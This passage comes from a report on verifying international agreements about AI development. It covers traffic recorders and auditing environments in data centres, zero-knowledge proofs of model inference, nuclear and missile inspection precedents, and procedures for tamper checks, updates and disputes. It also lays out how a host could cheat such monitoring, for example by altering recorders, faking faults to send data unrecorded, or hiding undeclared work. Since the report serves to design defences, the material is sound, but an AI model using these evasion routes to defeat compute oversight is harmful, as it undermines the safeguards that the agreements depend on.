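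Exact rounding can also give the auditor evidence of undeclared requests, because slipping them into a batch changes the batch size, which often changes the rounding of the declared answers. But the method has gaps. Some compressed models use operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The emulator also does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Most frontier models are of this type. The experiments did not cover training.

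The host could instead use software whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch. The company Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers this way, though its first version ran about 61.5% slower than normal, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *Detent* (2026) describes a later version that runs at close to normal speed, and *Vosti* (2026) notes that the widely used programs vLLM and SGLang now offer related modes. Such software makes replay simpler, but undeclared requests in a batch then leave no trace in the answers. A verifier worried about hidden work may therefore prefer ordinary software with recorded batch sizes.

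Fast replay also conflicts with withholding the answer, because an accelerator that receives the whole recorded text could be rigged to approve each next token. The trusted computer could reveal the tokens one at a time, which would lose much of the speed, or withhold the numbers from the last layer instead. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host could write any text, run the approved model over it and record correct numbers. The auditor therefore needs to check both the numbers and the choice of tokens.

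A host could also stitch together pieces of different training jobs and declare them as one. Baker and colleagues would therefore add rules for declared work, requiring, for example, that training data be in a verifiably random order and that any model in large-scale use have a declared training history.

### In the host's building or in a shared one

Harack and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a two-part scheme that puts only the recording devices in the host's data centre. The records are checked in a separate data centre that both sides have verified, so the accelerators for replay can be kept in one well-guarded place that serves many sites.

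In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart doubt that such a place would be easy to secure. Both sides would have to believe that it leaks nothing, which might take new AI hardware or extremely strict security. The host would also have to make its code accessible there. They suggest that in some futures a government might guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

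If the auditing environment is in the host's own building, the host's data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. But the verifier then has to leave its machines where the host could tamper with them. Every site also needs its own environment, and each one is another place where the verifier's computers handle the host's secrets. A leak of a few kilobits a second from the main data centre may be tolerable, but even a few bits leaking from the auditing environment to the verifier could matter.

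For an agreement covering a handful of very large sites, the host's building seems the better choice, because a few racks are much easier to guard than a data centre and the host gives up less control. A shared facility becomes more attractive with dozens of sites. Neither is ready to build, and the system overview lists even the power supply, the installation of each side's machines and the incoming data link as unsolved security problems.

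### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the verifier's machines would not need to access the host's data. The host runs the computation in a special mathematical form and produces a file. The verifier can check this file to confirm that the declared model gives the declared output, without learning the weights or anything else the host has kept hidden.

Generating a proof takes far longer than the original computation. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues consider such systems impractical because a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if every token needed its own proof. But the prover can run a finished answer through the model in one pass, so one proof can cover the whole answer. The verifier also needs proofs for only a sample of the answers.

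Each proof takes 803 GPU-seconds, so one GPU can make about 108 a day and 100 GPUs about 10,800. If they all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/10,800, or 0.028%, of that day's requests broke the rule. The 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of a 200,000-GPU site and would check one request in 1.6 million. According to the system overview, proofs for a model 100 times larger should take ten times as much GPU time, which would raise the limit to 0.28%. That estimate extrapolates from models of up to 13 billion parameters.

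Newer systems are much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens a second on one NVIDIA H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). They tested it on a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another system, which handles longer texts.

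| System | Parameters in the model | GPU time per proof | Daily proofs from 100 GPUs | False rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 10,800 | Above 0.028% |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 93,000 | Above 0.0032% |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active per token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in large batches | 930,000 | Above 0.0003% |

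FlashProve, in the last row, looks better than it is because it cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens, while requests on one large AI marketplace averaged about 6,000. Each proof also covers only one new token by default. A looser setting covers the whole reply at about the same speed, but it accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice.

A bigger difficulty is that these systems do exact arithmetic with whole numbers, while hosts normally serve models with rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest host would therefore fail a strict check unless it served the whole-number version to all its customers, since it can't know which answers the verifier will pick. Solberg found that one such version chose the same token as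 the original at 86% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, a loss many hosts could probably accept.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove ordinary serving without changing the model's arithmetic. Its main demonstration so far covers a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and part of its secrecy argument is unfinished.

The newer systems also do not yet hide everything a treaty would require. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. At 3,000 proofs a day, that would take roughly a week. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and whoever checks a proof needs the question and the answer, which under a treaty are among the host's secrets. The host would also have to prove that some hidden text matches the recorder's fingerprint and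 that an agreed screening program found nothing forbidden in it.

Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to prove the parts of training it covers for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, but a single step of a large training run can involve millions of tokens.

Proofs could nevertheless handle part of the audit before they can handle all of it. A host might use them to show which model answered a sample of test questions that the verifier wrote, since neither the questions nor the answers would be secret. Customers' conversations would still have to go through the auditing environment.

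## Installing and inspecting equipment that neither side trusts

Somebody has to build the recorders and the auditing computers, carry them into the host's building and connect them.

Arms control inspectors have long faced a conflict over who gets to handle monitoring equipment. The verifier has to know that a device reports truthfully, so it would like to build the device and keep the host away from it, while the host would like to take the device apart before letting it in, to make sure it collects nothing else. Either precaution gives one side a chance to alter the device, and whoever handles it last has the best chance. If the host keeps a recorder for a week to look for hidden transmitters, the verifier can no longer be sure that the host hasn't altered it.

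### How nuclear inspectors equip other people's plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear watchdog, leaves cameras, seals and radiation detectors in nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. In June 2025 it had about 55,600 items of equipment in use at its headquarters and in 59 states, at a cost of more than €259 million, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An older count from the American Nuclear Society included 1,563 cameras, 24,800 seals and 1,097 radiation-measuring systems, with 137 facilities under remote monitoring.

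The cameras take still pictures, which the IAEA says use less battery power than film and are easier to review. Software picks out the pictures that show movement, and inspectors compare them with what the operator said the plant was doing. Cameras cannot detect radiation, so unattended detectors measure it.

The agency assumes that the state it is inspecting may attack this equipment. In *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, Tolk and Zendel (2009) describe an adversary that knows everything about a device except its passwords and secret keys. The adversary probably has a copy to practise on, can counterfeit the case exactly and can reach every cable outside the sealed enclosures. It might also leave the device alone and change what it measures, for example by putting shielding in front of a radiation detector. Tolk and Zendel think that if the equipment isn't adequately protected,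 "I don't know" is the only valid answer the agency can give when asked whether anyone has ever tampered with it.

The IAEA's approach is to strongly protect a small part of each device. Its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a camera that keeps its sensitive parts and data in a sealed core and uses cryptography to prove that its pictures are authentic. Other people can replace parts outside the core without casting doubt on the pictures. The camera has to authenticate the data before they reach a cable that the host can touch. Authentication still cannot show that the camera was viewing the real room, and the agency was developing a laser rangefinder to detect objects placed in front of the lens. Similarly, if the host can feed a recorder false traffic, the recorder will sign that traffic as authentic.

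Sometimes the agency shares equipment with the plant's operator or the state. This saves money and reduces the staff's exposure to radiation, but it also gives a possible cheat a better view of how the equipment works. Tolk and Zendel set out several conditions for such *joint use*:

- The agency's head of safeguards approves each arrangement, after a fresh search for weaknesses in the equipment as the parties will use it.
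- The equipment stays under the agency's seals or under common seals, and the other party cannot open it without the agency present, even after a breakdown.
- The agency approves and installs every software update.
- The operator declares its own figures before it sees the agency's measurements.

The last condition is needed because an operator that knew the agency's reading could adjust its declaration to hide a small theft within the measurement error. Since 2009 an automated system has released shared data only after the operator or state has submitted an encrypted declaration. An AI host should likewise have to declare its jobs before it sees the verifier's power readings.

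Routine servicing takes fewer visits than it once did. Remotely connected systems send health reports every night, so technicians can often diagnose a fault from the agency's offices. They can also replace a faulty module without replacing the whole system. Plant staff can attach one type of electronic seal themselves, if an inspector checks it before anyone removes it. One camera system runs for about 48 hours after the host's power fails, and a portable camera can run for up to 100 days.

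The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended detectors were available more than 99.9% of the time, which it attributes to spare capacity, modular design and preventive maintenance. It calculates this figure from the number of failures per use, so the figure measures how rarely the equipment breaks down, but not how often somebody causes it to record false information.

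### Missile factories and a yes-or-no detector

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on making the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. Satellite images could not show which of the two was inside a closed canister. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live near the factory and watch its gate around the clock for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

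The procedure at the gate limited what the inspectors could learn. The factory declared any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and the inspectors measured it. They could look inside a canister only eight times a year. For the other canisters, they had an X-ray machine, CargoScan, which showed enough of a missile to tell a banned one from a permitted one. In March 1990, while the two sides were still arguing about how to operate the machine, the Soviet Union shipped several missiles out without a scan. Diplomats settled the dispute, and the monitoring continued until 2001.

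Harack and colleagues credit the treaty's success to this kind of equipment, which engineers had begun developing years before the signing. But the inspectors could check only what left through that gate. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from a different manufacturer and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Britain and Norway began working on a way to inspect nuclear warheads in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so a Norwegian inspector must not learn how a British warhead works. Engineers from the two countries designed an *information barrier*, a device that measures the gamma rays from a closed container, compares them with an agreed criterion and shows only a green or a red light. The detailed measurement, which could reveal the warhead's design, stays inside the device. In an exercise in Norway in 2009, the two countries swapped roles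 and used a radioactive cobalt source instead of a warhead.

The project showed that states with very unequal secrets can design such a device together. The engineers aimed for something simple and cheap, so that inspectors could choose some copies to use and others to take apart. They did not fully solve the problem of trusting the copy that took the measurement. The host can't safely let a device leave after it has been next to a real warhead, because it may have stored the measurement. A green light also shows only that the container holds material with the agreed properties, so a container of suitable plutonium that isn't a weapon might pass. No treaty has used the device so far.

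When a recorder in a data centre is retired, the verifier may likewise never be able to take it home and examine it, because it will have handled the host's traffic in readable form.

### The cameras that Iran ordered down

Iran accepted additional monitoring under a 2015 agreement with six world powers. In February 2021 it stopped giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access to recordings from the added equipment, although the cameras kept running. Cameras at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj were removed later that year, and in December the IAEA (2021) announced that Iran had agreed to replacements.

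In June 2022 Iran decided to remove 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring cameras. About 40 others stayed because they came under a separate safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The agency's inspectors took down the first cameras, in Tehran and Esfahan. Murphy (2022) reported that the cameras and their recordings were stored at those sites under the agency's seal. The seals could show whether Iran had opened the store, but they did not give the agency access to the recordings.

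Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, expected to lose track of Iran's nuclear programme within three to four weeks. In remarks quoted by the American think tank FDD (2022), he said the agency could reconstruct events over a short period but not over many months. By September he doubted that even full cooperation would close the gap. The agency would have to establish whether more than 15 months of unseen recordings were complete and accurate (The Jewish Press, 2022), and it would still struggle to confirm how many centrifuges Iran had.

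War then widened the gap. The agency withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and further attacks began in February 2026. Much of what the agency no longer knows is therefore due to the war rather than to the missing cameras. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what other sources could and could not establish:

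| What the agency needed to know | Other sources it used | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| How much enriched uranium Iran had on 13 June 2025 | Iran's reports, earlier inspections and past operating records | An estimated 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% |
| Where the uranium is now | Satellite images | Vehicles had visited a tunnel complex that once held some of it |
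| The state of the bombed plants | Satellite images and statements from Iran | Visible damage, but not what happened to the material inside |
| How many centrifuges Iran has | None that was sufficient | No figure, after more than five years without access to the workshops |

The estimate of the most highly enriched uranium was good because inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, so less than 2% depended on calculation. Nobody could make a similar estimate for the centrifuges, because workshops can produce many of them and they are easy to hide.

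International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power station in June and September 2026 but had no access to the country's other facilities after the February attacks (International Atomic Energy Agency; Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. In November, Iran refused to discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

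Monitoring can continue during a war. The IAEA reports that remote equipment helped it keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine while inspectors had trouble reaching some plants. The equipment was similar to that used where monitoring ended, but Ukraine wanted the monitoring to continue.

Evidence from a data centre should therefore leave the building as soon as possible. A recorder's fingerprints leave immediately, but the host keeps the traffic they came from. If the host left the agreement, the verifier would have no traffic to compare the fingerprints with. Auditing each day's sample on the following day would limit this loss to about a day of traffic, while a verifier that audited only during an annual visit could lose a year of it.

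### A procedure for a data centre

Nobody has installed an AI recorder under a treaty, but the nuclear and missile cases suggest an order of work:

1. Engineers from both sides agree on a design and publish it.
2. A factory builds more units than the site needs, and both sides record identifying marks on every unit.
3. After delivery, the two sides draw lots to decide which units go to laboratories for destruction and which go into the building.
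4. Each side puts its own seal on the crates of remaining units, and neither side opens a crate alone.
5. Technicians from both sides install the units together and check every cable against the plans.
6. The verifier stages violations to see whether the devices reveal them.
7. Inspectors return at random times, whenever the host changes equipment and whenever the records look wrong.

Protection against tampering has to be part of the first design, because Tolk and Zendel found that adding it later was expensive and perhaps sometimes impossible. They also recommend minimizing the surface that inspectors have to examine. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states develop the equipment jointly, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws. Publication helps both sides, since the verifier should assume that the host will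 get a copy of the device anyway.

**Random destruction.** The two sides should draw lots after delivery, because a cheat who knew the choice beforehand would alter only the units that were going to be installed. They can use the coin-flip protocol from the recorder so that neither controls the result. The identifying marks prevent a later swap and can be simple. Nuclear inspectors have long recognised metal seals by random scratches and solder smears inside the cap, and Harack and colleagues mention glitter and photographs for identifying AI chips.

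If a cheat has altered *a* of the units and the laboratories destroy a fraction *f* of all units, the chance that every altered unit escapes is about

(1 − f)^a.

The table shows the odds for a site that needs 150 recorder chips at $5,000 each, as in Cankaya's highest estimate. These odds hold only if the laboratories recognise every altered unit they receive.

| Units built | Units destroyed | Cost of the surplus chips | Chance of catching one altered unit | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
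|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | $250,000 | 25% | 95% |
| 300 | 150 | $750,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 2,850 | $14.25 million | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Destroying randomly chosen units for inspection is cheap and works well against a cheat who has to alter many of them. Harack and colleagues warn that it works poorly if one altered part is enough, and a host that wants to send out secret results may need only one blind recorder. Destroying 2,850 chips to protect 150 would cost about 0.14% of the price of a $10 billion site, but the laboratories would probably cost far more than the chips.

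Putting two recorders on every link would be a better defence. Suppose the site has 150 links, and the two sides also draw lots to decide where each of the 300 recorders goes. If two recorders have been altered, the chance that they end up on the same link is only 1 in 299. If they end up on different links, a false record from either would conflict with the record from the unaltered recorder beside it. Pairing does not stop an altered recorder from leaking the host's secrets, so the host has to check each device's output for leaks.

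The laboratories must also be able to recognise an altered chip. They can photograph one layer, remove it and photograph the next, but Harack and colleagues doubt that this would reveal the full design of an advanced chip with tens of billions of transistors. No one knows how to prove that two such chips are identical. Simple chips with larger features are much easier to check but slower. If a checkable chip could handle only 10 gigabits a second instead of 400, the site would need 6,000 of them instead of 150. The parties may prefer to use a few advanced chips and have each side's processors check the other's.

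The seals matter most while the units are in a warehouse or on a lorry, where nobody is using them and a swap would be easy. During installation, inspectors have to check the building as well as the devices. Harack and colleagues expect this to require many inspectors at first, to confirm that the rooms, machines and connections match the declared plans. Afterwards, sensors and occasional visits could handle most of the checking. The parties should also keep some sealed spares in the building, so that if a recorder fails, its link does not go unmonitored while a new one goes through the whole procedure.

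A device that works on ordinary traffic may still miss cheating. Kimpson, for example, found that a power monitor passed a simple check but missed disguised training. The verifier should therefore ask the host's staff to stage violations, such as running a forbidden training job disguised as customer service, sending an undeclared file, or connecting a spare cable. If the devices catch 300 out of 300 staged violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of violations of the kinds it tested.

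The host's staff will learn something from taking part in the tests. Tolk and Zendel advise hiding the signal that one sensor sends to start another, because an adversary could use it to find out how sensitive the first sensor is. Similarly, a host that knew which staged violations the devices had missed would know how to cheat undetected. The devices should therefore send their usual output during the tests, and the verifier should analyse it elsewhere. Harack and colleagues similarly distinguish the equipment, which both sides should be able to examine, from some of the test material, which has to stay secret.

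**Re-inspection.** Random visits should include opening some of the installed devices. Because the devices have handled the host's data, specialists from both sides would have to examine them inside the building. The host would then keep or destroy the remains. The verifier would have to bring its microscopes to the site or accept a less thorough examination. It could also compare a used device with an unused one from the same batch without exposing any traffic.

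*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could start parts of this procedure immediately, by counting chips and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay in their data centres. The prospects for more ambitious hardware are much less certain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that some experts think hardware-based verification between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The board also thinks that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software to build confidence that they contain no back doors.

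### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Fitting one sensor to each GPU in a large data centre could take 200,000 sensors, about 3.6 times the 55,600 items the agency has registered worldwide, which include laboratory and office equipment. Recording only the data centre's external network links would keep the number of sensors manageable but miss computation that stays inside.

Repairs would overwhelm a small inspectorate. If a quarter of the 96 or so daily failures expected at a site with 200,000 GPUs required someone to open a sealed case, inspectors would have to witness about 8,800 repairs a year there. The IAEA made just over 3,000 field verifications worldwide in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and has put its core group of inspectors at about 275. An AI verifier would need staff living beside the data centre,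 as inspectors did at Votkinsk, or would have to keep its seals off the parts that fail most often.

Nuclear equipment also changes slowly. By 2011 the agency had used its metal cap seal for more than 30 years, whereas a data centre may replace its chips and network links after a few years. If two rival states need three years to agree on a recorder, it may be too slow for the network links by the time they install it. The agency's camera offers a partial solution, because technicians can replace the parts around its sealed core. A recorder could keep the same trusted fingerprinting chip and add copies of it as traffic grows, but the parts that connect it to faster fibre would need a new inspection.

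The data are also much more valuable. Pictures of a cooling pond may have some intelligence value, but the traffic in an AI data centre can include customers' private records and the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. The agency can look at its own pictures, whereas an AI verifier may have to work from fingerprints and a one-bit audit result, which give it less information for telling a faulty device from a dishonest host.

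Inspectors can also measure uranium after a gap in inspections. If Iran lets them back in, they can weigh what they find and compare it with the last estimate of 440.9 kilograms, even if they cannot account for every difference. A secret training run, however, leaves a file that the host can copy in minutes and store on a few disks. Finding one copy would prove that the run took place, but no later inspection could prove that there had been no run or that the host had deleted every copy.

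## Agreeing on access, updates, faults and removal

Once a device is in the host's building, somebody has to power it, repair it, update it and eventually remove it. The host and the device's owner should settle all this before installation, because afterwards each can hold up the other. The host controls access to the building, and the owner usually controls the software.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes many of the terms for Outposts, its product for running cloud services on customers' premises. AWS delivers and installs a rack of servers and manages it from one of its cloud regions. The customer supplies power, cooling and a network connection, according to Digital Marketplace's *AWS Outposts*, a service description for British public bodies.

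### Title, entry, outages and return

| Clause | Main options | What favours each |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Owner keeps it; host takes it | The owner wants the hardware back; the hardware is cheap enough to scrap on site |
| Space and power | Host supplies them free; owner pays | The host benefits from the device; only the owner does |
| Entry | Owner's staff on request; escorted visits | Repairs are urgent; the site holds secrets |
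| Remote login | Permanent; opened by the host each time; none | Repairs are frequent; the data are sensitive; the device has one simple job |
| Logs | One side keeps them; both do | The sides trust each other; either might later deny something |
| Outages | Each side bears its own loss; the side at fault pays; both pay into a fund | Losses are small; causes are easy to prove; losses are large and causes disputed |
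| Government demands | Owner complies and tells the host; owner holds nothing readable | The owner needs the data to provide the service; it does not |
| End of term | Return; destruction on site | The device holds no secrets after erasure; nobody can be sure of that |

AWS keeps title to Outposts equipment, according to the terms of Verizon, which resells the service. Netflix usually passes title to the internet provider. The host has the machine either way, but title affects who may legally open it. AWS's customer agreement, in the copy held by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, forbids customers to reverse engineer its services or software. A data centre that hosts a recorder instead needs an explicit right to take sample units apart and look for hidden transmitters.

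An Outposts rack needs a strip of floor 61 centimetres wide and about three metres deep, including clearance. *Site requirements for Outposts rack* forbids the customer from changing the building in a way that makes it harder for AWS to reach, service or remove the equipment. An agreement on recorders should include the same rule and also forbid the host from adding a cable without telling the verifier.

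AWS's terms for a palm scanner that it also installs in customers' buildings are stricter about entry. The customer must give AWS's staff prompt and reasonable access for repairs and inspections, and may not make them sign anything first. No military site or rival state would accept that. The host would want the inspectors' names in advance and an escort for them, but long notice would also give it time to remove an illicit probe. A workable compromise is a list of inspectors whom the host has already vetted. They could arrive at any hour and wait at most, say, two hours for an escort, while the verifier's cameras monitor the equipment.

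The owner can log in remotely without having access to the host's data. AWS states in its service terms that its staff have no technical means of reading customers' content on servers built with its Nitro system, and that it logs every use of the administrative controls. A hospital could ask a model's developer for the same arrangement, and should also ask for a daily hash commitment to the log, because a log that only the developer holds is poor evidence in a dispute between them.

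An AWS Outposts customer carries most of the risk from its own building. AWS's promises that depend on physical security, power or networking do not cover Outposts, according to ConductAtlas' *Outposts physical security AWS commitments do not apply*. This is fair when the host controls those things and wants the service. Risk is harder to divide for a recorder, because a breakdown of its wardens could cost a large site tens of millions of dollars a day. If the verifier had to cover that loss, the host could profit by breaking the equipment, but if the verifier paid nothing, the host would bear the cost of a device it may never have wanted. Both sides could instead pay into a fund that covers part of the loss, so that the host still wants a quick repair.

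No contract can reliably stop a government from demanding data. AWS, for example, promises not to access models that customers have adapted from its Nova family, except to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It is safer if the owner never holds the sensitive data. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the developer receives neither the hospital's questions nor the answers, so it can't hand them over. But a government could still order the developer to sign new software that copies them, which is one reason for the hospital to want a say over updates.

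At the end of the term, an AWS Outposts customer can renew, continue month by month or return the equipment. Before returning it, the customer shuts down its virtual machines, deletes the stored data, detaches its networks and destroys the Nitro key. Destroying the key matters most, because the disks hold only encrypted data, which is unreadable without it. This takes moments, whereas overwriting the disks of a large AI server can take hours. *AWS Outposts end-of-term options* tells customers to leave the rack running until an AWS team arrives to collect it. AWS may charge for equipment that goes missing before the carrier accepts it, according to ConductAtlas' *Outposts server lost device fee*.

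When the hardware is removed, a hospital would destroy the key protecting any patient records left on the disks, and the developer would destroy the key protecting the model's weights. Each should watch the other do this. Destroying the developer's key doesn't protect the weights if somebody at the hospital has already copied them out of memory. A recorder that has handled a rival state's traffic should probably never leave the building, so the parties need to agree in advance on how to destroy it there.

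### Who controls updates

If the owner can update a device's software without the host's consent, it can change what the device does. For example, one update could make a recorder that now sends out fingerprints send out customers' questions. But a host that can veto updates has a strong incentive to block a repair if it discovers that the recorder misses packets of a certain length.

Under AWS Managed Services, AWS runs a customer's cloud systems. The customer can veto or delay something AWS asks to do, but under the terms, AWS is not liable for any damage that results. For a recorder, the equivalent would be to count all traffic on the affected link as unverified until the host accepts the repair.

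| Method | What it prevents | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint signing: the device accepts only software that both sides have signed | Secret changes by either side | Either side can block a repair | Auditing computers, whose screening software has to improve |
| Notice period: the owner may update after a fixed wait | Surprise changes; permanent deadlock | Known flaws stay open during the wait | A developer's model in a hospital |
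| Fixed function: nobody can change the device's logic | Harmful updates of any kind | Every repair means new hardware | The part of a recorder that computes fingerprints |

Joint signing works best if each side compiles the source code itself and signs only when the results match. To avoid deadlock, the parties could add a third signer and accept any two signatures, but the verifier and the third party could then approve a change that exposes the host's secrets. To reduce that risk, the parties could let two signers approve a repair but require all three for anything that adds a new output. They would sometimes argue over which kind of change an update was, but much less often than if every update needed all three signatures.

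If updates that repair flaws arrive every five weeks and each must wait out a 14-day notice period, the hardware will be waiting for a repair 40% of the time. The agreement needs a shorter wait for emergencies, and a rule that the hardware's owner must explain afterwards why it used the shorter wait, so that it doesn't treat every update as an emergency.

Using fixed-function devices avoids the argument over updates because their function never changes. Replacement chips would be cheap for a large site, but each batch would have to go through the whole installation procedure again.

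A change in cryptography is the most likely reason for such a replacement. In December 2026, eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum methods, according to the newsletter thezvi. A recorder that can sign its reports only with an older method might be obsolete within a few years. Engineers should therefore put the signing function in a separate module that both sides can replace without touching the fingerprinting chip.

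### From a mismatch to a finding

A stray bit flip, a software error and a deliberate fraud can all produce the same mismatch. If the verifier treats every one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, and if it accepts every excuse, the agreement is worthless. The parties need a procedure with deadlines that they fix in advance. One possible version is:

1. A second recorder takes over the link within seconds. If there isn't one, the link closes. Both sides log the time.
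2. Within a few hours, technicians repeat the failed calculation on different machines and check the power, the cable and the receiver. If the fault is obvious, they replace the part and record the cause.
3. Within three days, inspectors from both sides open the device together inside the building, compare it with a sealed spare and examine the camera footage.
4. If they still have no explanation, the host submits more records from the same period to the auditing environment, which may now release a short description of the problem as well as a pass or fail.
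5. A panel that the parties appointed before the dispute decides whether the cause was a fault, negligence or cheating, or that it remains unexplained.

The fourth step can distinguish an isolated fault from a pattern. If 1% of that hour's records are false, replaying another 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. An isolated bit flip would probably leave those 300 unaffected. The host has to reveal a little more, but only for one period and only after failing to explain the mismatch by other means.

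A finding of "unexplained" needs its own consequence. Without one, a careful cheat will destroy the evidence to get that finding. But treating it as proof of cheating would be unfair to an honest host with a strange fault. A reasonable middle course would be to inspect more often for the next six months and respond more harshly if unexplained events accumulate. If a host openly orders the equipment out, as Iran did with the inspectors' cameras, the other party should treat that as a decision to leave the agreement rather than as an unexplained event.

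A device that stops reporting needs the same procedure with shorter deadlines, because nobody can later replay traffic that was not recorded. The hospital's case is simpler. If its server fails attestation, the most likely cause is an unapproved firmware update, so the contract should set a deadline for the developer to respond.

### False alarms and excuses

Cheating is not worthwhile for a host when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain, assuming that the verifier always punishes detected cheating and never punishes an honest host. Both assumptions matter because the host compares its risk of punishment if it cheats with its risk if it behaves honestly.

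This example uses a penalty worth three times the gain and a 50% chance of detecting a violation within a year. The table shows what happens when the panel makes mistakes, assuming that false alarms occur independently of cheating and that the host pays the penalty at most once a year.

| Panel's mistakes | Risk for a cheat | Risk for an honest host | Extra expected penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
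| None | 50% | 0% | 1.5 times the gain |
| It excuses 40% of detected violations | 30% | 0% | 0.9 times |
| False alarms lead it to punish 40% of honest hosts | 70% | 40% | 0.9 times |
| It makes each mistake 20% of the time | 52% | 20% | 0.96 times |

The two mistakes weaken deterrence equally. At 40%, either one makes cheating worthwhile, although the second makes the verifier look tougher. At 20%, either alone would leave an expected penalty of 1.2 times the gain from cheating, which still deters it, but both together reduce the expected penalty to less than the gain.

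False alarms also wear out the people who investigate them. A site with 300 recorders, each failing once in five years, would have 60 faults a year. If the host cheated once that year and the system caught it, only one alarm in 61 would be real, and a tired inspector might well dismiss it. If quick technical checks explained 95% of the faults and didn't mistake the violation for a fault, only four cases would remain, one of them real, and inspectors could give each proper attention.

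Some faults are inevitable, so the parties may agree on how many the verifier will excuse each year. An honest site that averages 60 independent faults a year would exceed a limit of 80 in fewer than one year in 100. But in a year with 60 real faults, the host could fake another 20 without consequence.

A host can benefit from faking a recorder fault if the link keeps carrying traffic while the recorder is down. Even if a recorder on a 100-gigabit link worked 99.9% of the time, about as reliably as the IAEA's cameras, the link could carry about 394 terabytes unrecorded in a year, or almost 200 copies of a two-terabyte model. Two recorders that failed independently would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year, which is too short to send even a quarter of one copy. However, the host controls the power and could cut it to both at once. Closing the link whenever no recorder is working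 removes that benefit, which makes it much safer to excuse real faults.

### Why hosts would accept monitoring

Hosts have accepted monitoring mostly because it helps them run their machines or because they can't buy the machines without it. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence began as a tool to help hosts run their machines and has moved towards being a condition of buying them.

NVIDIA first described the software as an optional service for spotting overheating, power spikes and failing GPUs. The customer installs a program, called an agent, that reads data from each server and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. The version that became generally available in May 2026 is free, and NVIDIA has published the agent's source code. The agent cannot change the server's settings, but it also collects signed evidence that each GPU is genuine and has approved firmware, which NVIDIA checks daily or on demand.

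An optional tool does little against smuggling because, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, an operator with something to hide can decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made its tool compulsory for *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) based outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported the requirement as part of a wider push on export controls. The software will let operators show American export-control officials where their chips are, and NVIDIA will also make physical checks after delivery.

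TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs, perhaps half the number at one very large site. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. It also has not given a start date or explained exactly how audits will establish location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

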